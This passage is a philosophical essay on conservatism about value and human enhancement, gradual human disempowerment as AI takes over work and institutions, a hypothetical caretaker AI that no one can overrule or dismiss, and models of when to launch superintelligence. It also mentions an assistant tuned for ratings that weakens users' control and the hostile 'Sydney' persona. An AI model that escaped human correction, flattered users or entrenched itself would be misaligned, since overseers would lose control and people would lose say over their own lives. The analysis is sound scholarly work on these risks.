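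Nebel suggests that raising or lowering human intelligence could degrade existing ways of life, and that Cohen's principle counts this as a reason against both. This argument would not depend on the coincidence that made Bostrom and Ord suspicious, that humanity happens to have reached the best level of intelligence. On this view, the present level matters because people have built friendships, jokes and traditions around it, though they would have built others around a different level.

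Nebel calls this only a "partial" rescue, because the reason to preserve a way of life may be weaker than the reasons to improve it. The double reversal test gives some idea of how weak. A conservative who would not poison the water to stop a 5-point rise must think either that the benefits of the rise outweigh any damage to existing ways of life, or that causing such damage is worse than allowing it.

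The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* argues that Cohen's principle is status quo bias turned into a theory. People with this bias would find the principle attractive, which is a reason to be less confident in it. But a bias towards the familiar does not explain Job's grief well, because he is not overestimating how good his first ten children were compared with the second ten.

Job's case also shows how a preference can reasonably change with what exists. Before the disaster, he should want to keep the children he has. Years later, he can love his second ten children and would be right to refuse to exchange them for others. These preferences are consistent because he holds each at a different time, about the children he has then. But Nebel warns that people can use the conservative principle to excuse an ordinary reluctance to change, and that they should be most careful when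 the present arrangement harms someone.

### Who pays for preservation

Bostrom gives a good test of that warning. He imagines visitors who want Earth's ecosystem preserved, including its suffering. The visitors are right to admire it, since forests and oceans full of wild animals are valuable and no copy would have the same history. But the harm of preserving it falls on the animals that starve or die of parasites, while the visitors enjoy the result.

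Suppose visitors to Earth could cure cystic fibrosis but refused because they saw human courage in the face of illness as a unique feature of the planet. Many patients do show that courage, but people would probably object to the refusal, and patients could rightly answer that they would rather be cured. Someone who wants to keep all wild nature exactly as it is may be making the same mistake with other animals.

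Cohen's limit on injustice doesn't fully settle the matter, because usually no one is to blame for suffering in nature. But that suffering is still bad, and conservatism gives no reason to preserve bad things for their own sake. Conservatives object to losing the good things that come with them, as with envy and the rest of human nature. If people could cure a disease in wild deer and leave the deer and the forest otherwise as they were, a conservative would have little reason to object. But if ending the suffering required replacing the deer with machines that looked like them, the loss would be much greater, and people would have to weigh it against the suffering prevented.

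### Slow and sudden, chosen and imposed

Brennan accepts many of Agar's worries but thinks they apply only when enhancement happens too fast. He proposes that people make moderate improvements, get used to them, and then improve a little further, generation after generation. The final result would seem radical to people today, but nobody would go through a radical change. To ensure this, he would measure each person's abilities from about the age of two and allow only moderate enhancement beyond that level. Larger changes would have to come before birth or in early childhood, when a person has few values or memories to lose.

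Preserving a person's identity is a reason to prefer slow change only if identity depends on how she changes. The cellist could end up with the same abilities and the same indifference to her friends after one night or after 60 years, and if that final state made her a different person, the slow route would replace her too. If instead a person survives through, for instance, overlapping memories and intentions, then continuity is what favours the slow route. Even if the woman who wakes after the overnight treatment is strictly the same person, she may have lost most of what she cared about, which is what troubled Agar.

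If she changed gradually, she would care each year about most of what she had cared about the year before. She could decide which of those things to keep, and her friends would have time to change with her. She would never lose everything at once, though Bernard Williams's worry about a character that changes too much would still arise over a long enough life.

Small steps do not always provide this kind of continuity. A town keeps its theatre if it restores it one room at a time, but not if it demolishes it every decade for a slightly better one. Cohen's inequality can even favour a single large replacement over several small ones. With a particular value of 3, it rules out going from a value of 10 to 12 and then from 12 to 14, but allows going straight from 10 to 14.

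Continuity affects how much people lose through a change, but even a gradual change can wrong them if they didn't consent to it. Suppose a government secretly put a drug in the water that made citizens a little calmer each year for 30 years. They would notice no break in their lives and might be happier at the end, but the government would still have wronged them. Whether they remained the same people in the strict sense matters little to how much they lost or whether they were wronged.

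People can also consent to a treatment without consenting to everything it does. Deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, relieves symptoms but leaves some patients feeling unlike themselves. Brennan reports that they may wonder whether a new trait comes from them or from the device. He expects people who seek enhancement to cope better, because they would want psychological changes and could prepare for them, but he admits that there is no evidence for this yet.

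Slow change has the advantage that people can renew their consent as they go. The cellist could try a small improvement, find that she enjoyed playing with her friends less, and stop. That safeguard would disappear if the treatment also removed her wish to stop, or if nobody could undo the change, as when a whole society's values are locked in.

Her consent also cannot cover other people. Small children cannot consent to the early enhancements in Brennan's plan, although they cannot consent to their schooling either. Adults who refuse enhancement could be worse off because others accept it. Agar fears that radically enhanced people might gain a higher moral status and treat everyone else roughly as humans now treat other animals.

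A long series of acceptable steps can also lead to an outcome people would never have agreed to. Bostrom and Ord imagine repeated poisonings, each followed by a therapy and then a recovery, until average intelligence is far above today's. They ask at which point anyone should have refused, and they expect no good answer. They see this as support for enhancement, but someone who shares Agar's worries could see it as showing how a way of life might disappear without anyone deciding to end it.

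A minority language can die without anyone being forced to give it up. In each generation, parents choose to speak a little more of the majority language at home because it will help their children find work. The change is gradual enough that neighbours can always understand each other. The great-grandchildren may be richer and have no wish to go back, but they need a translator to read the family's old letters.

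## How delegating problems can cost people control

A society could lose, without noticing, the ability to run or change the systems that keep it alive, much as a family can lose the language of its old letters over a few generations. People would first rely on a system because it solved a problem better than they could. Their own skills would then decline from lack of practice, and institutions would gradually stop needing their labour, taxes or consent. Eventually people would be unable to correct or reverse the arrangement. This is called disempowerment, the loss of people's ability to influence what happens to them and to correct mistakes.

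### The Machine and the cruise ship

The English novelist E. M. Forster described the whole sequence in his 1909 short story "The Machine Stops". People live underground in separate rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, music, medical care and conversation at the press of a button. Each worker learns only one small duty, and over the generations the Machine becomes something nobody understands as a whole. Then the music develops strange noises and the bathwater starts to smell. People complain to a committee and, when nothing improves, get used to it. Eventually the apparatus that repairs the Machine breaks down too. Nobody can mend it, and when the Machine stops, the people who depend on it die.

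The ending shows the danger of depending on a machine that can fail, but one character, Kuno, objects to the Machine long before anything breaks. Making it more reliable would not have resolved his complaint. He wants to reach the Earth's surface by his own effort, and the authorities threaten to expel him for finding his own way out.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls a modern version of the danger "enfeeblement". In *Human Compatible* (2019), he worries that people who leave more and more work to AI will gradually lose the knowledge they need to maintain their civilisation. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, quotes his image of people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Unlike passengers on an ordinary cruise, who give up control only until they get off, these people would have nowhere to get off and would not know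 how to sail the ship themselves.

### What happens to a skill that a machine takes over

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Such results would give a hospital a good reason to rely on the software.

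In 2025 researchers in Poland, led by Krzysztof Budzyń, reported that doctors who had become used to the AI software found adenomas less often when they worked without it. The study covered 1,443 unassisted colonoscopies at four centres. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of those done in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done in the three months after. Sánchez treats this as a signal that needs testing, because a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes, such as a different mix of patients.

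A later trial did not find the same decline. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). The researchers counted how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations at first, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after losing it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the first and last rates did not differ significantly. Experienced doctors' rates barely changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

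That counts against a large and rapid loss of skill. It is weaker evidence against a small one, because the less experienced doctors were also gaining months of ordinary practice, which could have hidden it. Three of those seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the work of six doctors and concluded that learning with AI had improved trainees' later colonoscopies. The same software may help beginners learn where to look while allowing experts to look less carefully. None of these studies can show what would happen to a profession in which nobody had ever worked without AI.

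People can lose a skill without losing control. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. They argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values.

To look for such losses of control, researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's AI assistant, Claude. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Problems were more frequent when people discussed their relationships. Some users asked for complete romantic messages, apparently sent them word for word and came back for more. A few regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

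Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that trains its assistant to earn good ratings could therefore weaken its users' control over their own lives while giving them answers they like. But the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because they could not see what people did after a conversation ended.

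Institutions can also have a reason to remove the person altogether if an AI performs better alone. In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 74% without the AI model GPT-4 and 76% with access to it, while the model alone scored 92%. This was one trial with no real patients, but a manager who saw only those scores might question whether the doctors were adding anything.

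### Why institutions might stop needing people

A hospital that notices its doctors losing skills can retrain them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger problem, in which many sensible decisions to use AI add up to a permanent loss of human influence. This could happen without any AI rebelling or any sudden leap in what AI can do.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot run without people, so they have to keep people alive, fairly capable and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this second protection is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

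Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee to earn money, which they spend on what other people supply. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60% of national output, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply, firms that kept human staff would lose business to firms that did not, and money would no longer go mainly to workers. This change could start before AI could do the work, because fewer people would train for jobs they expected to disappear.

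People might still be comfortable as they lose control. Suppose their income once made up the whole economy, then doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold. Their share falls to 2%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people have more than before but direct a much smaller share of economic activity. It could become absolute disempowerment if AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy, making necessities too expensive even for someone with twice the old income.

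Culture has a similar protection against harmful beliefs, because those that ruined everyone who held them have usually died out with their followers. AI systems could write, recommend and pass on ideas among themselves, so an idea might spread without doing people any good. Kulveit and colleagues give the early and mostly harmless example of "Sydney", a moody, sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it. Those texts became training data for later models, some of which adopt the character after a few lines of prompting.

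Human culture could flourish and still lose its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but whose communities remain marginal within modern states.

Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so even rulers who cared little for their subjects had reasons to educate them and grant them some rights. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have fewer such reasons. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a "rentier state", which lives on something like oil revenue and has less need to listen to its citizens. A government with automated forces would also not depend on soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need its help to understand their own rights.

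The comparison with oil gives the argument some support but doesn't prove it. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a change in where a state gets its money. A defender of the argument can reply that Norway still needs its citizens to work as teachers, nurses and police. No state has yet been able to do without its citizens entirely, so we don't know what would happen if one could.

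### How one loss leads to another

People might hope to use one of these systems to protect themselves from another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people depend on the state when it no longer needed their taxes. Citizens would lose the influence they had from funding the government, which could use their dependence on its payments to put pressure on them.

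Other remedies have the same weakness. If the state restricted manipulative AI content, it would gain more power over what citizens read. If voters gained more direct power over the state, so would anyone who could shape public opinion. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence both governments and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

This could happen even if every AI faithfully did what its owner asked, and even if some owners asked for protection. Suppose a company director tells her AI to keep all her human staff. The AI obeys, her costs stay high, and she loses her customers to a rival who gave the opposite instruction. Both AIs have done what their owners wanted, but both owners may regret the result. Bostrom's argument about competition removing conscious enjoyment has the same structure.

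Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, higher taxes on AI revenue and AI "delegates" that would argue for people's interests. They acknowledge that firms will try to evade any rule that costs them money and that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this story leaves out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. In the story, each loss makes the next more likely and nothing counteracts the trend, but real societies argue, organise and change course. Jedlička borrows a comparison from Alex Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

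People's beliefs about AI will also affect what happens. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a political upheaval before anyone has built it. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that economic and military competition would weaken it. Jedlička is right that they give it much less attention than the forces working against it, and their scenario becomes permanent only if resistance keeps failing. Timing may matter most. A strike works because employers need the strikers, so workers have the most power while AI can do only part of their jobs. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during this period and collapse later. If they are right, people will have the least reason to protest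 during the period when protest would be most effective.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes another way to miss the opportunity. Institutions that use fast AI systems start to see human deliberation as too slow, so they delegate more. People then get less practice making decisions and become worse at it, which makes consulting them seem even less worthwhile. Eventually they can no longer contest what the institutions decide. Each step is plausible, but any of them might not happen. The doctors in Norway kept their skill after months of using AI, and a law can require a hearing even if it is slow.

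Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain their influence. This can happen even if humanity survives and prospers, but delegation alone does not establish it, because people may still be able to replace a system or change the rules it works under. The evidence from hospitals shows nothing close to permanent disempowerment, since a hospital can still turn its software off and give the work back to its doctors.

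### Capacities people would need to keep

Turning a system off remains a real option only if some people know how to manage without it and others can tell when that is necessary. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) asks what people would still have to learn if AI carried out every task perfectly, an assumption that rules out AI's mistakes as a reason to learn.

Yao replies that something that performs tasks perfectly still cannot settle which tasks are worth doing or who should be accountable for them. People therefore need to be able to set goals, give reasons, challenge decisions, and refuse or revise an arrangement. They also need to take part in the activities that teach them how to do so. Yao calls this learning "post-instrumental" because its purpose is no longer mainly to produce essays, reports or code.

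For example, a woman applies for a public benefit and receives a clear decision that applies the rules correctly. She thinks one of the rules is unfair, but nobody she can reach knows why it exists. Yao calls this loss "capacity dissolution" and distinguishes it from ordinary loss of skill. Specialists may be as skilled as ever, and people may have a formal right of appeal, but they no longer develop the judgement to use that right well.

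This does not require everyone to understand everything. The applicant needs someone who can explain the rule, that person needs enough independence to question it, and some institution must be able to change it. Yao suggests that before adopting a system, institutions should ask what people will stop learning if it works. They may not mind if people stop learning long division. But if students would stop learning to judge evidence, a university could let them write essays with AI and then ask each student to defend her sources against an objection she has not seen.

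Institutions could use such arguments to protect pointless routines. Yao accepts this danger and says that difficulty has no value in itself. People learn nothing from filling in the same form three times, but they may learn a good deal from explaining a choice before handing it over. AI can also help people learn, for example by raising counterarguments a student had missed. Yao's list is a proposal about what people need, and nobody has yet measured whether using AI weakens these capacities.

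Rousse thinks Russell's account of enfeeblement misses a deeper loss, which is that people who knew how to run their civilisation could still stop caring what became of it. For Rousse, caring is a set of skills that people keep by using them. People need to be open to things they did not expect to matter, put vague concerns into words, commit themselves without guarantees, and make and keep promises with others. The phrase "sexual harassment", for example, helped women recognise a common form of mistreatment and organise against it. If AI put every concern into words for people, they might lose the ability to find such phrases themselves.

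The two accounts fit together, because a right of appeal is useless to an applicant who no longer cares what happens to her. But Rousse admits that caring is morally neutral, since drug cartels also care about their business. It is also unclear whether convenience makes people care less, since a man whose AI handles his mother's medical paperwork may spend the time he saves sitting with her.

### A caretaker that never makes mistakes

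Yao's perfect AI has no authority to choose goals. Suppose people also hand that authority to a caretaker AI, which nobody can overrule or dismiss. The caretaker always knows what is good for people, pursues only that and never makes a mistake. It keeps everyone healthy, settles disputes fairly and almost never stops anyone from doing what they want.

If control matters only as insurance against error, its value is roughly:

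value of control = (chance that the caretaker errs × loss that people could then prevent) − cost of people's own errors

If a caretaker has a 1% chance each year of making an error that does 1,000 units of harm, keeping control spares people an expected 10 units of harm a year. If their own mistakes would do 4 units of harm a year, control is worth 10 − 4 = 6 units a year. If the caretaker never errs, control is worth −4 units a year, and people should give it up.

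However, no one could know that the chance of error was zero. People would have only a record of good results, and if they had lost the skill to assess those results, they would have to rely on the caretaker's own reports. Insurance against error is therefore a strong reason to keep control over any real system. Imagining a perfect caretaker helps test whether there is another reason.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. This is more demanding than the common view that people are free as long as nobody actually interferes. Pettit imagines a slave whose kind master never gives him an order. The slave does as he likes, but only because his master lets him, so he is not free. On this view, people under the caretaker are not free either, however well it treats them. If freedom of this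 kind is valuable for its own sake, they have lost something that good treatment cannot replace.

Some of what is bad about the slave's position would not apply to people under a caretaker. The slave has to watch his master's moods and has a reason to flatter him, because the master's kindness might end. People who were certain of their caretaker's goodwill could speak their minds. Critics of Pettit, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue that the slave is unfree because his master is likely to interfere at some point. If interference were impossible, they would see little to object to.

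The same things could happen every day in two worlds even if only people in the first could dismiss the caretaker, as long as they never wanted to. A hedonist has to say that these worlds are equally good if everyone feels the same in both. Many people will prefer the first, but some of them may be picturing a caretaker that could go wrong, just as people who refuse the experience machine may be worrying that it will break down.

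It is also unclear whether a machine can dominate anyone. A river can ruin a village but cannot dominate it, because a river has no will. If the caretaker is only a complicated mechanism, it might be more like the river. But its designers decided what would count as good for people. If later generations cannot change that decision, they are still subject to the designers' judgement, even though the designers may have died long ago.

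Rousse cites the psychologist Alison Gopnik's observation that good caregivers help the people they look after to become independent. A mother who still made every decision for her 40-year-old daughter would have failed her, even if each decision was right. So if running their own affairs is part of what is good for people, a perfectly benevolent caretaker would hand back control unless people would lose something more important as a result. Anyone who describes such a caretaker as keeping control for ever is assuming that control matters less than whatever the caretaker provides.

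Someone can value control for its own sake and still accept that other things sometimes matter more. Most people would want a machine in charge of hospitals if keeping people in charge meant 10,000 avoidable deaths a year, but many would accept slightly longer waiting times to keep people in charge.

### Doctors, engineers and taking a task back

Delegation has so far made people much freer. Few patients who take Trikafta, a cystic fibrosis drug, could explain how it works, but it has added years to their lives and freed hours of each day. Someone who refused to rely on anything she did not understand would have no electricity, no medicine and little time for anything but survival. So the number of tasks people delegate is a poor measure of how much control they have lost.

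A surgeon has great power over an unconscious patient, yet few people would say she dominates him. He agreed to the operation, could have chosen another surgeon and can sue if she is careless. Other surgeons can recognise bad work, and medical schools train her successors. These safeguards protect him even if he knows nothing about surgery. Yao makes the same point about democracy, where citizens leave lawmaking to representatives but keep elections, courts, journalism and opposition parties.

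The imagined caretaker has no rival or successor, and no colleague can judge its work. Real AI systems need not be like that. A hospital could use AI for most colonoscopies and still have its doctors perform enough without it to stay competent.

If doctors did one colonoscopy in ten unaided to maintain their skills, and the detection rates from the trial of 685 patients held, about 14 in every 1,000 patients would go home with an adenoma that the AI would have helped to find. The hospital could offer patients examined without the AI a second examination with it. If it could not afford to, it would have to explain to them why keeping its doctors in practice was worth the risk.

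## What follows for the pace and direction of advanced AI

A hospital that keeps its doctors in practice accepts a small risk to today's patients to preserve a skill that later patients may need. Governments and AI companies face a similar but much larger choice. Building superintelligence quickly may bring cures and longer lives sooner, but the AI might kill people or leave them in a world without much of what they valued. If governments and companies wait, people will go on dying of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured.

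### Russian roulette or surgery

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares it to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during it but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and ageing will kill nearly everyone now alive within decades. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, so he does not count future generations.

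His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

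This holds as long as *x* is below about 97%. The general threshold also allows for changes in how good life is:

highest acceptable risk = 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m is yearly mortality and q is quality of life, with subscript 0 for before the launch and 1 for after it. The formula can represent worries about lost purpose, identity or control as a lower q₁. The first two rows of this table give Bostrom's own results, and the last two apply his formula to cases where life gets worse.

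| Quality of life after the launch | Highest acceptable risk if people then live 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if people then live 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as good as now | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Two-thirds as good | 95.7% | 0% |
| Half as good | 94.3% | None |

If superintelligence makes lives 35 times longer, halving their quality hardly changes the conclusion about launching it, but if it adds only 20 years, a one-third drop in quality would make even a perfectly safe launch pointless. So people who worry that a solved world would be hollow disagree with Bostrom mainly if they also doubt that lives would become enormously longer, or think that quality could fall almost to zero.

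The formula in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that life after the launch is worth living, but it could be worse than death. One online commenter objects that the powerful might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If survivors had an even chance of 1,400 good years or 1,400 equally bad ones, the average quality of life would be zero, and launching would not be worth any risk of death.

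### How long to wait

People may also be able to launch later, once research has made the AI safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. The table gives some of his results for how long to wait.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
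| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest delays are warranted when the starting risk is high and safety research moves at a moderate pace. If the research is very fast, the risk soon falls far enough that there is no need to wait long, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little.

His formula implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to:

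(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch when it reaches about 19%. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch at about 69%. At 69%, another year of research would lower the risk by about 0.7 percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, each losing a 31% chance of a very long life, which slightly outweighs the gain in safety.

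The figure of 2.5% is questionable. It comes from assuming that people with 40 years left on average die at a constant rate. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. The rate is this low because most people alive today are decades from death. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using 0.8% in the formula raises the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. Still, the case for hurrying depends on when people would otherwise die, as well as on how many years they have left on average.

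Other changes to the model have smaller or mixed effects. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or end it. Allowing for this caution makes the best delays somewhat longer. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting the future by 3% a year changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching now is best again, since impatient people don't want to wait for a better life.

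Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. In one version of the model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then at 25% for a year, and more slowly after that. If such a system already existed and carried a 20% risk, the best pause would be about 1.3 years. He therefore favors developing the AI quickly and pausing just before using it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should keep testing the system during the pause, and launch sooner if it passes and later if it fails. He adds that testing helps only if the people in charge will act on the results.

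The best pause is longer if medicine improves without superintelligence before the launch. If death rates fell to the 1-in-1,400 level by then, the best pause for a system with a 50% risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3. Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complain that the paper treats this as a variation on the main model and never estimates how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because most of the urgency comes from assuming that only superintelligence can save people now alive. Researchers can already add decades to some lives with drugs like Trikafta, though nobody has done anything similar for ageing.

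### What life-years leave out

These results would be the same if humanity ended with the people now alive. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this focus on people now living alarming, especially from a philosopher whose earlier work stressed the enormous value of future generations.

One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model assuming that people care a little about those generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, launching after eight months gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for everyone who might live later, they could wait 11 years, which would lower the risk at launch from about 19% to 6% and leave them a life expectancy of 1,008 years. In every case the commenter tried, being willing to give up a tenth delayed the launch by at least four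 years.

Bostrom notes that the probability in his model could equally stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch would kill. On the person-affecting view, a launch certain to kill one person in five would then count the same as one with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. Anyone who cares about humanity's future should think the second launch is worse, because it might leave no survivors to have children. Yet hardly anyone would approve of the first, which would kill 1.6 billion people so that the others could live for 1,400 years.

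Launching superintelligence would risk everyone's life, including the lives of people who had refused, whereas a heart patient who accepts a one-in-five risk is risking only her own. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He also doubts that most people would accept a substantial risk of extinction for the chance to live to 1,000. He cannot support going ahead on the grounds that people are confused about what they really want, as a supporter might argue, because he considers that paternalistic.

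Bostrom leaves the question of future generations to later work and writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Philosophers often work out what a view implies without endorsing it, so the disclaimer is reasonable. Häggström replies that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first, since policymakers may take it literally.

Even people who accept the person-affecting view may want different launch dates for advanced AI. An 85-year-old is unlikely to survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 15-year-old almost certainly would, and could then face a much lower risk from the launch. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would generally favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain.

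He considers the view that life is like a cup that is full after about 70 years, which would favour the young. He rejects it because illness and loneliness, rather than age itself, may explain why extra years can seem unappealing. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that people want to go on living at 80, but it cannot show whether they would still want to at 800, which Bernard Williams doubted.

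### Surviving and flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, considers the whole future rather than only the people now alive. His model has two parts:

expected value of the future = chance of surviving × value of the future if people survive

"Surviving" means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, for example through extinction or permanent disempowerment. MacAskill measures a future's value as a percentage of the best humanity could feasibly achieve. He illustrates the model with numbers close to his own views: an 80% chance of surviving and a future 10% as good as the best.

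On these numbers, the expected value is 8%. Removing all risk to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Ensuring that any surviving civilisation reached the best future would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. Improving quality from just 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all risk to survival.

A loss of quality therefore matters much more in MacAskill's model than in Bostrom's. If a hollow or badly governed future were only half as good, the expected value would fall from 8% to 4%, the same loss as cutting the chance of survival from 80% to 40%. People in Bostrom's model can accept a large drop in quality because they are choosing between a short life and a very long one, whereas the choice in MacAskill's may be between two very long futures, and the drop affects everyone who will ever live.

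The size of the possible gain does not show that people can achieve it. MacAskill thinks improving the future may be harder than protecting it, and he concludes only that the two deserve roughly similar priority. His 10% is a judgement about how much better things could be, because nobody can measure how close a given future would come to the best feasible one.

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill defend that judgement in an essay in *Better Futures*. They compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an island. A ship may reach a large, close island without careful navigation, but they think this island is probably small.

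They imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion happy people live as they like, science advances safely, nature recovers, and there is no war and very little suffering. That would be far better than the world today, but it could still miss most of the value that was possible. For instance, its people might create huge numbers of conscious digital minds and treat them as property, or they might be wrong about wellbeing. A civilisation devoted to art, friendship and achievement might waste most of its resources if only pleasure matters, while one full of blissful minds with nothing else in their lives might lose almost everything if art, friendship and achievement do matter.

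Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may behave like a product of several factors. Suppose a future scores 1 out of 1 for health, peace, knowledge and freedom, but 0.1 for how it treats digital minds. Its average score is 0.82, but the product is only 0.1. A loss of purpose or human control does much more damage if the factors multiply than if they add, just as a loss of enjoyment or meaning does in a single life.

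Moorhouse and MacAskill's way of measuring value makes their conclusion harder to accept. They call one future more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of extinction would be better than the certainty of the second. So if common-sense utopia is less than half as good as a near-best future, people should hope for a 60% chance of the near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction over the certainty of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is not intuitively obvious, and that choosing such a gamble for other people might still be wrong. Someone who shares G. A. Cohen's attachment to existing things has a further reason to refuse the gamble, because extinction would destroy all of them.

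### Viatopia and the long reflection

If the best future is hard to reach, people might try to decide exactly what it looks like and build it. MacAskill calls this "utopianism" in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) and thinks it has a bad record, because every generation has produced supposedly perfect societies that its descendants found repellent. He expects the same to be true of our generation.

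The opposite approach is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill sees much merit in it, but he doubts that it can handle the arrival of superintelligence, when people would face many enormous problems at once. They would have to decide, for example, whether to speed AI up to cure disease or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. In his view, fixing whatever seems most urgent might lead them to choose short-term gains that make the long-term future worse.

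He proposes aiming for a "viatopia", a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, even if no one yet knows what that future is. Similarly, lost travellers can climb to higher ground and look around before they know where to go. One version of a viatopia is the "long reflection", which he and Toby Ord had promoted earlier. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take time to debate what a flourishing society would be like before committing to one.

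MacAskill describes a viatopia by adapting the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want. A society's primary goods might include wealth, scientific knowledge, technological capability, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. People would also need to keep many futures possible, reflect on their values, and debate in ways that let better arguments win. Technological capability is on the list because it is useful for almost any goal, so the proposal does not depend on it being good in itself.

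But the items on the list can conflict. Faster AI development could bring wealth sooner while increasing the risk of catastrophe, and *Viatopia* does not explain how to weigh the two. MacAskill calls the list provisional and leaves the details for later essays. Until they are settled, people who want to develop AI quickly and people who want to wait could both claim to be heading for a viatopia.

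Defenders of piecemeal engineering could also reply that people learn what works by trying things and correcting their mistakes, and that a long debate might teach them less. A society could do both, running experiments while it reflects on its values, as long as it can undo the experiments that fail.

### Lock-in and keeping options open

Lock-in threatens both approaches, because people can't correct a mistake once it has become practically impossible to change.

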